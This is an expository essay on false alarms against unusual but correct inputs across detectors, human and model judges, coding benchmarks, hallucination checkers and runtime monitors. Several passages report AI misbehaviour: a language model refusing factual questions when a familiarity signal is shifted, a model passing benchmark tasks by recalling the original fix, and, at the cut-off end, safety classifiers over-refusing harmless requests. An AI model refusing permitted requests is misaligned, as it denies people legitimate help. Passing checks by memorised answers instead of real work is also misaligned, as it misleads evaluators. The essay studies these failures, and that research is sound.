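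Another application gives the user a list of possible labels, instead of one, that should contain the right label 95% of the time. Two standard methods met this target on average for ImageNet but fell short for atypical inputs. Setting separate thresholds by confidence and atypicality improved the results for those inputs. The average list shrank from 21.3 labels to 15.6 with one method and grew from 4.2 to 9.1 with the other.

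### Lower trust without rejection

In all these uses, a high atypicality score changes how much confidence the system reports, but the input still gets an answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they want to make predictions reliable for all inputs, including rare groups, rather than divide inputs into "in" and "out". *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, instead counts abnormal forms of a target object as out-of-distribution. An origami hog could therefore be out-of-distribution under the *OODBench* definition but only atypical under Yuksekgonul and colleagues' approach.

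The drawback of answering every input is that a toaster with the same logits and atypicality as the penguin would also be classified as a bird, with a confidence of 0.55. The atypicality score is no better than Mahalanobis distance at telling the toaster from the penguin, since both measures rank inputs in the same order.

False alarms can also return at a later step. If a system refers every prediction with a confidence below 0.6 to a person, it would accept the penguin prediction at its original confidence of 0.71 but refer it after recalibration lowers the confidence to 0.55. The referral may be reasonable if predictions about such inputs are often wrong, but this prediction was right, so the review would only confirm it.

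### One new input without a label

The atypicality score needs only the stored class averages and the spread of the features, so a running system can compute it for a single new picture. Most of the other methods, including the consistency score, the logit margin and the signed entropy, cannot be used this way because they compare a prediction with a given label. Several of them also need a record of the whole training run. Pickler and colleagues define a wrong-label detector as a method that works on an existing dataset, and note that it need not apply to new examples.

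Replacing the missing label with the classifier's own prediction doesn't solve this. The label then always matches the prediction, so every sign in the signed entropy is positive and the score becomes ordinary entropy. The logit margin becomes the negative of the gap between the two highest logits, which is another measure of confidence. Both scores lose the information that separated hard pictures from mislabelled ones.

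An out-of-distribution detector needs to distinguish new pictures of atypical but legitimate examples, such as penguins in a bird dataset, from pictures of unrelated objects, such as toasters. Success at finding label errors, such as mislabelled pictures of robins, is little evidence that a detector can do this.

These methods can still improve the data behind a detector, for example by removing a mislabelled toaster from the birds that a nearest-neighbour detector has stored. But they may also remove correctly labelled penguins, because these are among the pictures most easily confused with errors. If cleaning deletes 20 of the 30 penguins in a training set, a new penguin will have fewer neighbours and be more likely to cause a false alarm. Having a person check the flagged pictures before deleting them would avoid much of this damage.

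## Studies of evaluators that judge unusual but correct outputs

A person reviewing flagged pictures can see at once that a penguin is a bird, but an unfamiliar answer to a question is often harder to recognise as correct, whether a person, a set of automatic tests or a language model grades it.

A grader may prefer a familiar answer to an equally correct unfamiliar one and still accept both as correct. Preference studies of people or model judges therefore provide only indirect evidence about false alarms.

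### Typicality bias in human preferences

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people favour typical text in these choices. They measured an answer's typicality by the probability it gets from a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Unlike Rosch, who had students rate how typical different birds were, they did not ask people to rate typicality.

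They describe a rater's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the base model. (The published formula also includes a noise term.) If $\alpha$ is positive, raters reward predictable text for its own sake.

To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, then tested whether the difference in average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) predicted which answer got the higher helpfulness score. It did, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another, each with a standard error of 0.07.

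An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher score, so it would win about 59% of the time instead of 50%. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave slightly smaller values of $\alpha$, 0.46 and 0.49.

The control depends on accurate correctness scores. If a rater missed an error in the less typical answer, the pair would wrongly be treated as equally correct. Typical answers may also be more helpful because their wording is clearer, for example. The analysis of the matched pairs had no other predictor, so it can't separate a preference for familiar text from a preference for clear text.

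Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because there was no control for correctness, so the preferred answers may have been more probable only because more of them were right. With 2,500 pairs, a result has to exceed about 52% to be clearly above chance, and the lowest result, 51.6%, does not.

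### How training can amplify the bias

Even a modest bias can have a large effect once developers train a model on these preferences. In the standard theory of such training, the trained model $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If $\gamma$ is 3, these become 0.89, 0.11 and 0.004. The rarest joke almost disappears, although no rater called it bad.

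The HelpSteer estimates can't be used directly in this formula because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so it is uncertain how much diversity real models lose to this bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models don't always lose diversity, and that some models on some datasets give more varied answers than the target.

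Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several answers and their probabilities, a method that made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The method changes what the model writes but does not correct the raters' bias.

Filtering outputs can have a similar effect to biased preferences. In a simulation, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) repeatedly fitted a model to its own outputs, keeping only those close to a verifier's reference data. When each new batch replaced the old data, the rare component of a mixture vanished with samples of 100 and 300, and nearly vanished with samples of 500. Keeping the old data slowed the loss but did not stop it.

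### Model judges and probable text

In UltraFeedback, one of the four extra datasets, the preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people. GPT-4 preferred the more probable answer in 57.5% to 60.2% of pairs, depending on the base model, compared with 56.2% to 60.8% for the human raters of HelpSteer-v2. The comparison is rough because the prompts and answers differed, but it provides no evidence that GPT-4 was less biased than people.

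*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared how model judges and human evaluators rated texts of differing perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the text. The model judges rated low-perplexity texts higher than the humans did, whether or not the judges had written them. The paper concludes that judges may favour their own writing because it is familiar to them.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that a judge may rate its own text highly because the text is better. This is why the comparison with people matters. But if people also favour typical text, human ratings are an imperfect standard, and the difference between models and people shows only how much more the models favour it.

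Later work suggests that perplexity explains only part of what judges prefer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gave a judge pairs of answers in different languages, one correct and one incorrect. The judge's preferences had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, or 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at equal perplexity differences, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English. A correct Chinese answer could therefore lose for reasons other than being hard to predict.

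Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, varied familiarity by experiment. They kept each multiple-choice question and its correct answer fixed, and changed how well known the three wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. Models had to recognise a correct answer that was in front of them, which is close to what a judge does. These are the shares of questions that five models got right:

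| Model | Wrong options chosen at random | Wrong options all better known than the answer | Wrong options all less known than the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |

The two larger models lost six or seven percentage points when the wrong options were famous, while the three small ones lost none. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name unrelated to the question may be easier to rule out than a plausible local one.

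The strong negative correlation between being right and choosing a popular option gets more emphasis than the accuracy figures, but the accuracy figures are more informative. The design produces most of the correlation, because if every wrong option is better known than the right one, every error means choosing a better-known option.

They also looked at questions that five of the small models had already answered correctly without seeing any options. When given options in which every wrong answer was better known than the right one, the models chose correctly only 52% of the time. Popular names seem to make models miss questions they can otherwise answer. But the multiple-choice format might cause some of the errors, so confirming this would require the models' accuracy on the same questions with randomly chosen wrong options.

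*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports another test, in which models chose between two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of questions, but errors were no more common in those questions, so fame alone did not explain them. The errors seemed to come from specific associations, such as between a scientist and an institution or award, that overrode a detail in the question.

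### Coding tests that expect a particular solution

A test suite can reject a correct answer for being different, even though it doesn't measure how probable the answer is. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that solves it. The change must pass hidden tests that came with the original programmer's fix, along with tests that check that nothing else has broken.

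OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that the tests in SWE-bench were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. To remove such cases, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

The February 2026 audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found that many such problems had survived. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

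| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for extra features that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

One task required changing a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that it reads type hints, the notes in which programmers record what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The task description never mentions the name, so a working solution fails if its function is called something else. The tests compare each solution with a single example, the original fix, on a detail that doesn't affect whether the program works.

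The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, and the 49 with over-specific tests make up 9.8%. These are minimum figures because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Their tests accept the solutions o3 usually writes, but some may still reject correct solutions that are less usual, and an audit that starts from one model's failures can't find those tests.

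The audit also does not show that the rejected solutions were atypical. Many programmers might choose a name other than `get_annotation`, in which case the test rejects the typical solution and accepts a rare one. These tests penalise any difference from the reference, whether or not the solution is unusual.

A model can pass an over-specific test if it has seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A model without this knowledge could write equally good code and still fail.

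OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate review using AI agents found 200. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that pass rate must come from broken tasks.

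The engineers named low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks. Loosening tests to accept unusual solutions can make this worse if the new tests check too little.

Another way to grade a code change is to ask whether a project's maintainer would merge it. A maintainer can see that a function with an unexpected name works, and can notice an incomplete fix that the tests miss. But maintainers also want code that follows the project's conventions and that others can maintain, so they may reject a working change because it is unusual. A sensible rejection is therefore not necessarily evidence that the code is wrong. For judging correctness alone, testing the behaviour the description asks for and having a person review the failures should raise fewer false alarms on unusual code.

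### True but little-known facts

Checks on factual answers can be too literal in the same way. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023) counted an answer as a hallucination (an invented statement) if it did not contain the reference answer word for word. People agreed with this rule in 98 of 100 sampled cases. One of the two exceptions was a correct answer about the girdle of Hippolyte, which the rule rejected because it did not contain the reference answer, "Magical Girdle".

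*A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (2025) uses typicality in its scoring. Its truthfulness measure is the share of three-character sequences in an answer that are reasonably common in a set of reference answers. Rare sequences count as signs of error, so a correct answer can score lower because it contains an unusual name.

Many hallucination detectors rely on the probability the model assigned to its own words. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested five such scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, such as a date or a place name, of which 15% were wrong. For each score, they chose the threshold that best balanced catching errors against avoiding false flags.

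Plain probability caught 74% of the errors, but only 18% of the units it flagged were wrong. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 60%. The best score, which also considers context, caught 66% of the errors with a false alarm rate of about 19%. It tended to flag names even when they were accurate, including "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale". Yeh and colleagues did not group the names by how well known they were, so the results don't show whether obscure names were wrongly flagged more often.

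*SpanUQ* (2026) did make that division for another detector, whose AUROC was 0.953 for people with more than 100,000 Wikipedia page views a month and 0.937 for those with fewer than 10,000. The difference is small, but the AUROC within each group does not measure how many false alarms a shared threshold would cause. Suppose true statements score 0.1 and invented ones 0.4 for famous people, while the scores for little-known people are 0.5 and 0.8. The AUROC is a perfect 1 in each group, but any threshold low enough to flag the invented statements about famous people also flags every true statement about little-known people.

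Such a shift is plausible. In the detector's training data, the average uncertainty was 0.48 for little-known people and 0.16 for famous ones. Most of this difference was not visible in the test set because the researchers had balanced it by level of uncertainty. Some of the extra uncertainty is probably justified, since models make more mistakes about little-known people.

Other studies measure the opposite error, accepting false content. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models classify sentences as true or false. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 58.2% of the false sentences, and it caught more when the subject was popular. Its false alarm rate works out to about 11%, up from about 4% without the reasoning, but the researchers did not relate false alarms to popularity. In *HalluLens* (2025), by contrast, models accepted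 the fewest invented places at middling levels of popularity and more at both extremes.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) gives direct evidence that unfamiliarity can stop a model from answering. Gemma-4-12B sometimes refuses questions about people and places. Brzezinka found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to familiarity and shifted the activity along it. Shifting one way raised refusals for well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and shifting the other way cut refusals for unknown ones from 73% to zero. The facts did not change, so changing the familiarity signal alone was enough to make the model refuse.

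### Facts that nobody can check

A detector's designers need to know which statements are true, which is harder to establish for obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles written by a language model. The articles started from one subject and moved to related ones that were more obscure at each step. The share of claims that the checkers could verify fell from 94% to 56%, while the share they could show to be false stayed below 2%.

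Most of the remaining claims were unverifiable because Wikipedia and other sources contained too little information about them. A grader who counts every unverified claim as wrong would flag at least 42% of the claims at the deepest level without evidence against any of them. The share of claims at that level that are true could be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%, so the figures also don't establish *LLMPEDIA*'s interpretation that the model did not state more falsehoods about obscure subjects.

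A companion study, *LLMpedia* (2026), gives overall figures of 68.4% true, 30.5% unverifiable and 1.2% false for GPT-5-mini.

The same difficulty can affect the labels that researchers use to train detectors. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) labelled statements automatically with a language model and web search. In a test with planted errors, this process wrongly labelled 15.8% of correct items as hallucinations, in part because search engines sometimes failed to find relevant evidence. If searches fail more often for obscure facts, a detector trained on the labels will learn to score those facts as more likely to be hallucinated. The best detectors in the study caught about 70% of hallucinations at a false alarm rate of 10%. Using them to cut hallucinations substantially also lost about half of the correct answers.

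*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that detectors that read a model's internal activity should have a third label, "neither", for statements that the model has too little information to classify as true or false. Human graders could use the same label for claims they can't verify. The label would stop both kinds of evaluator from recording a lack of evidence as an error, but it wouldn't show which obscure claims are true.

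### When suspicion is justified

One reply to all this is that unfamiliar answers really are wrong more often, so an evaluator should be suspicious of them. There is good evidence for this when a model has to answer whatever question it gets. Brzezinka asked Polish questions about real people and cities, and Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked factual questions drawn from a public database. These are the results by how well known the subject was, with the earlier figures for comparison:

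| Measure | Least known | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, Bielik-11B on Polish subjects | 6% | 68% |
| Correct answers, LLaMA-3-8B | 5% | 52% |
| Claims verified as true in model-written articles | 56% | 94% |
| Claims shown to be false in model-written articles | under 2% | under 2% |
| AUROC of the detector tested by page views | 0.937 | 0.953 |

A checker that flagged all of LLaMA's answers about the least-known subjects would be right 95% of the time. Its false alarm rate would be 100%, because it would also flag every correct answer. Doubting any one of these answers is justified, but flagging them all doesn't help someone find the 5% that are correct.

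It also matters whether the question or the answer is unfamiliar. A question about an obscure film is hard, but a wrong answer to it may be a famous name. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. Across the three topics, about 40% to 70% of its wrong answers were better known than the correct ones. An evaluator that trusted familiar names would be more likely to accept a famous but wrong director than an obscure but correct one.

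Cheang and colleagues found that such errors are also hard to detect from a model's internal activity. A model may output the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. With LLaMA, detectors had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69 for errors that relied on associations like this, and 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that did not. The detectors mostly measured whether the model was recalling something it had learned, rather than whether the answer was true. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) similarly found that models recognise a name well before they have reliable facts about it.

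Popularity can still improve a confidence estimate if it is fitted to the right quantity. Ni and colleagues improved confidence estimates using how well known the question's subject and the answer were, and how often the two appeared together in Wikipedia. Across six models, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.356 to 0.050. These averages don't show how much the method lowers confidence in correct answers that are rarely written about.

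Obscurity is a weaker sign of error when a model lists facts of its own selection than when it answers specific questions. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined facts that a model had listed this way and found no significant loss of accuracy for little-known subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that the effect of popularity depends on the model. For Llama 4 Scout, between 51% and 54% of statements were correct at every level of popularity. Obscurity probably matters less in these lists because a model can leave out what it hasn't learned, whereas it often guesses when asked a question.

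It is therefore reasonable for an evaluator to check an unfamiliar answer more closely, but unfamiliarity is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The extra check can help only if it uses something other than familiarity.

### Checks that ignore familiarity

Proof checking in Lean is the clearest case. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. A small program at its core checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier definitions and results. It doesn't compare a proof with other proofs, so an unusual proof passes if every step is valid, just as a standard one does. People rate 34 as a poorer example of an even number than 2, but the Lean proofs that they are even have the same form. One shows that 1 + 1 = 2, and the other that 17 + 17 = 34.

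Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. A mistake is easier to miss when the definitions are unfamiliar. A correct proof in ordinary prose also has to be translated into Lean before Lean can check it. This takes more work in fields with few existing Lean definitions, so failing to produce a Lean proof is not evidence that the argument is wrong.

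Tests of a program's behaviour can accept unusual but correct solutions, provided that they check only what the task asks for. If the task is to sort a list, a test can confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items, whatever method the program used. For factual claims, a reliable document can support a statement to which a model assigns a low probability, but such documents are scarcest for the obscure subjects where a check would help most.

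Essays, advice and jokes have no comparable check, because nobody can list in advance everything a good one must do. Evaluators have to use judgment, and the HelpSteer results suggest that they tend to favor predictable outputs. This preference may be especially misleading for jokes, since a joke that everyone can predict is usually not funny.

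## Evidence from runtime monitors and deployed systems

A runtime monitor checks a working system and can flag, block or refer an input or output. Most inputs are legitimate, so nearly all of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose that 100 of a million inputs are foreign, and that a monitor catches 95% of foreign inputs and flags 5% of legitimate ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 527 is correct.

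The same monitor would look excellent in a benchmark with 10,000 foreign pictures and 10,000 legitimate ones. It would raise 9,500 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be right. In the first case, at least half of the alarms would be right only if the monitor flagged no more than about one legitimate input in 10,500.

Rare but legitimate kinds of input can cause a large share of a monitor's false alarms. If they make up 1% of about a million legitimate inputs and the monitor flags 30% of these rare inputs, they cause about 3,000 false alarms, or roughly 32 for every foreign input caught.

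### Rejecting errors instead of unusual inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should reject the inputs that a model gets wrong, whether or not they are unusual. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

In out-of-model-scope detection, a perfect monitor accepts every input for which the model's answer $f(x)$ matches the correct answer $\Omega(x)$, and rejects all others. It would accept a penguin that the classifier labels "bird" and reject an ordinary robin that the classifier labels "fish". A false alarm is therefore a correct answer that the monitor flags.

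One advantage of checking whether the classifier was right is that nobody has to decide where the training distribution ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 pictures by a factor of 2, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, and at a factor of 4 it fell to 37.9%. Its errors are easy to identify even though it is unclear which of these pictures should count as out-of-distribution.

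They then tested how well a perfect OOD detector would catch the classifier's errors. They simulated this detector by using the known labels of which pictures were legitimate and which were foreign. The test covered 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 foreign datasets with two kinds of network. When the foreign pictures showed new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median scenario, because the classifier also mislabelled some legitimate pictures. With altered pictures of known classes, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

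The 7% would be far higher in a system that rarely receives foreign inputs. In the example with a million inputs, suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of the legitimate ones. It then makes 49,995 errors on legitimate inputs and 100 on foreign ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch the 100 but miss the rest, which make up 99.8% of all errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to detect foreign inputs or errors. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) likewise reports that methods designed for OOD detection often make error detection worse. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds, takes error detection as the goal.

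This goal also affects which examples engineers should use to build a monitor. One of the six monitors, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training pictures and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. When Guérin and colleagues left out the training pictures that the classifier had mislabelled (for example, 127 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10), the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%. The share of rejections that were correct stayed at 68% after rounding, although a statistical test found a slight decline.

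The training pictures that the classifier mislabelled were often outliers, so leaving them out made the boxes smaller. If the classifier mislabels a few odd penguins in training but labels most new odd penguins correctly, some of the new ones may now fall outside the box.

### Cartoons, origami and toys

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose nearly the same standard and test it on ImageNet classifiers. Under this standard, a monitor should accept every picture the classifier labels correctly, including those in an unusual style, and reject every picture it mislabels, including any from a class it never learned.

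One of their test sets, ImageNet-R, comes close to testing atypical but legitimate examples. It has 30,000 pictures of known ImageNet classes in forms such as cartoons, origami, toys and tattoos. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, labelled 36.2% of them correctly. Rejecting the whole set would discard those correct answers, but accepting it would let through nearly twice as many wrong ones.

Averly and Chao set each threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. The first two columns of results below come from the *Supplementary Materials* (2023) to their paper, and the last column is calculated from those figures and the classifier's accuracy.

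| Score | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 14.2% | 34.2% | 59% |
| Largest logit | 49.0% | 5.0% | 85% |
| Energy | 53.6% | 4.2% | 86% |

All three scores flagged correct answers about these pictures more often than the 5% rate for ordinary photographs. The energy score flagged them at more than ten times that rate.

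Averly and Chao conclude that softmax confidence is generally best at separating right answers from wrong ones. The table alone is weak support for this, because softmax confidence flagged fewer correct answers than energy but accepted eight times as many wrong ones. A stricter softmax threshold might have given results more like energy's. The comparison on ordinary photographs is fairer, because every score flagged 5% of correct answers. Softmax confidence accepted 61.7% of the wrong answers there and energy accepted 74.9%, so softmax was better but still missed most errors.

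Setting the threshold from correct answers alone also makes the monitor stricter. With softmax confidence, it accepted 45.1% of unfamiliar texture pictures, down from 66.0%. By my calculation, it flagged about 13% of ordinary legitimate photographs, up from 5%. The classifier had mislabeled around 70% of those flagged photographs, so Averly and Chao would count most of the extra alarms as successes.

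The error-based standard is fairer to penguins than the usual one because rarity alone is never a reason for rejection. But it changes only the monitor's goal. A running monitor has no access to the correct answers and must still estimate errors from the same confidence scores and distances, so it can still reject a correctly labelled penguin.

### Correct answers that depend on a ruler

It may also be reasonable to reject some correct answers. If a classifier is right about a foreign input by luck, that is little evidence that it will be right about the next one.

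Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained classifiers on skin photographs and breast ultrasound images without rulers or written annotations, then tested them on 478 images that contained rulers or annotations. They also made a copy of each test image with the ruler or annotation covered by pixels from elsewhere in the same image. The classifiers got some diagnoses right only when the ruler or annotation was present.

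Among images with rulers or annotations, filtering by softmax confidence raised the share of remaining diagnoses that were right only because of those objects. Anyone who measured only accuracy would have counted these as good predictions.

Distance-based monitoring had the opposite weakness. These are the AUROC figures for one of the two networks:

| Images and score | Detecting the ruler or annotation | Detecting a wrong diagnosis |
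|---|---|---|
| Skin, softmax confidence | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| Skin, Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 |
| Breast, softmax confidence | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Breast, Mahalanobis distance | 0.771 | 0.527 |

Mahalanobis distance was much better at finding the foreign objects, but it was little better than chance at finding wrong diagnoses on the breast images.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) also argues that a prediction is not trustworthy just because it happens to be right. In its tests on skin images, Mahalanobis distance detected red ink, which resembles a skin lesion, better than green ink. Taking the features from a different layer of the network could remove that advantage, so whether a monitor flags a pen mark can depend on both the ink's colour and the layer used.

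I think the luck argument is right about these cases but doesn't justify rejecting every unusual input. If a diagnosis stays the same after someone erases the ruler from the picture, there is no reason to think the ruler produced it. A clinic whose doctors routinely put a ruler beside a mole would also consider such pictures legitimate and want a classifier that can handle them. But the erasing test works only when the unusual feature is a removable object, unlike the features that make a penguin an unusual bird.

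*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to deal with luck. The model in the paper locates the corners of a runway in pictures taken from an approaching aircraft. The researchers broke its internal features into 512 components and sorted these into "content", such as runway edges, and "style", such as haze or colour. The monitor discards a prediction if the model has found too little content relevant to the task, even if nothing else about the picture looks suspicious.

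A monitor like this could accept a runway in odd lighting because the edges are still there. It had an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of the components, but the test set was artificial, so the false alarm rate on real approaches could be quite different. A component counted as content only if it behaved the same way across images from two simulators and two satellite sources, so a real but uncommon marking that appeared in only one source might have counted as style.

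### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

The most informative test of complete monitors also comes from aviation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used 2,212 simulated pictures of 79 runways. A small object detector had to draw a box around the runway in each picture, and it made an error on 20.2% of them.

They compared three monitors:

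1. The first checked operating conditions, by testing whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range for a normal approach.
2. The second was an OOD monitor. It flagged a picture if its brightness, colour saturation, entropy or number of edges was extreme compared with the training pictures.
3. The third was an error-based monitor. It used boxes around the outputs that the model had produced for correct detections in training.

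Dario and colleagues report each result as a share of all pictures. The table below converts their figures into shares of the errors, the correct answers and the alarms.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Error-based | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

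The model made errors on 20% of the pictures, so about 20% of random alarms would be right. The OOD monitor's alarms were hardly more accurate, but it was deliberately simple, so this doesn't show that every OOD monitor would do as badly. The error-based monitor caught about as many errors with fewer than half the false alarms, as Guérin and colleagues would expect.

Together, the three monitors wrongly rejected 31% of all pictures, or 39% of those the model had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that this is not good enough for a safety-critical system. The results don't show whether the rejected pictures came mostly from a few unusual runways, which is what we most want to know here.

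The second experiment altered the pictures. In the heaviest simulated fog, the model still gave the right answer for 71% of the pictures, but the OOD monitor flagged 95% of them. With light camera noise, the model gave the right answer for 68%, and the monitor flagged almost all of the pictures. The error-based monitor flagged far fewer correct answers in both cases, but it also missed most of the errors.

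Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rate because such conditions are rare. They had also specified the system for clear daylight, so it is required to reject fog. The same rejections would be false alarms at an airport that needed landings in fog.

### Rare diseases and roadside bins

These are laboratory tests, not alarm records from aircraft in service. The medical and driving studies below are also tests on stored data, so they can show how designers treat rare cases but not how often a system in a hospital or car would reject one.

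Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, tested detectors on more than 14,700 microscope slides from five public collections. In some tests, they counted rare diseases as out-of-distribution. As with the rare skin conditions, this choice makes more sense for a classifier that distinguishes only two kinds of lung cancer than for a general pathology service. The threshold accepted the usual 95% of slides from the known classes, so the results again do not show whether the other 5% were mostly odd-looking.

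Some work on autonomous driving treats inputs as out-of-distribution simply because they are rare. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives unusual road signs and rare objects as examples, including objects that were in the training data if the model failed to learn them because there were too few examples. But unusual road signs are still legitimate signs that drivers have to obey.

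LiDAR measures a scene with laser pulses and records it as a cloud of points. Most of the points come from road and buildings, and very few come from bicycles. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary OOD scores fit the common classes too closely and fail on the rare ones.

Their own detector correctly gives a high score to an armchair lying on the road, but it also gives high scores to rubbish bins beside the road, which they describe as roadside anomalies. Training contributed to the bins' high scores. Many points in the dataset have no class label, and most of these belong to ordinary things such as bins, parking meters and lamps. Training pushes the estimated probability that such a point is foreign up to 0.9.

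A high score for a bin is correct if the detector is supposed to mark everything outside its list of classes, but passengers would reasonably call it a false alarm if the car slowed down for every bin. The detector reached an average precision of 61.31% on a set of real road hazards, more than ten times the previous best. Unlike AUROC, average precision reflects how rare the hazards are, but it doesn't separate alarms about bins from alarms about the road surface.

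### Refusals of harmless requests

Language-model developers have figures from real traffic. They often use a safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Over-refusal means blocking or declining a harmless request.

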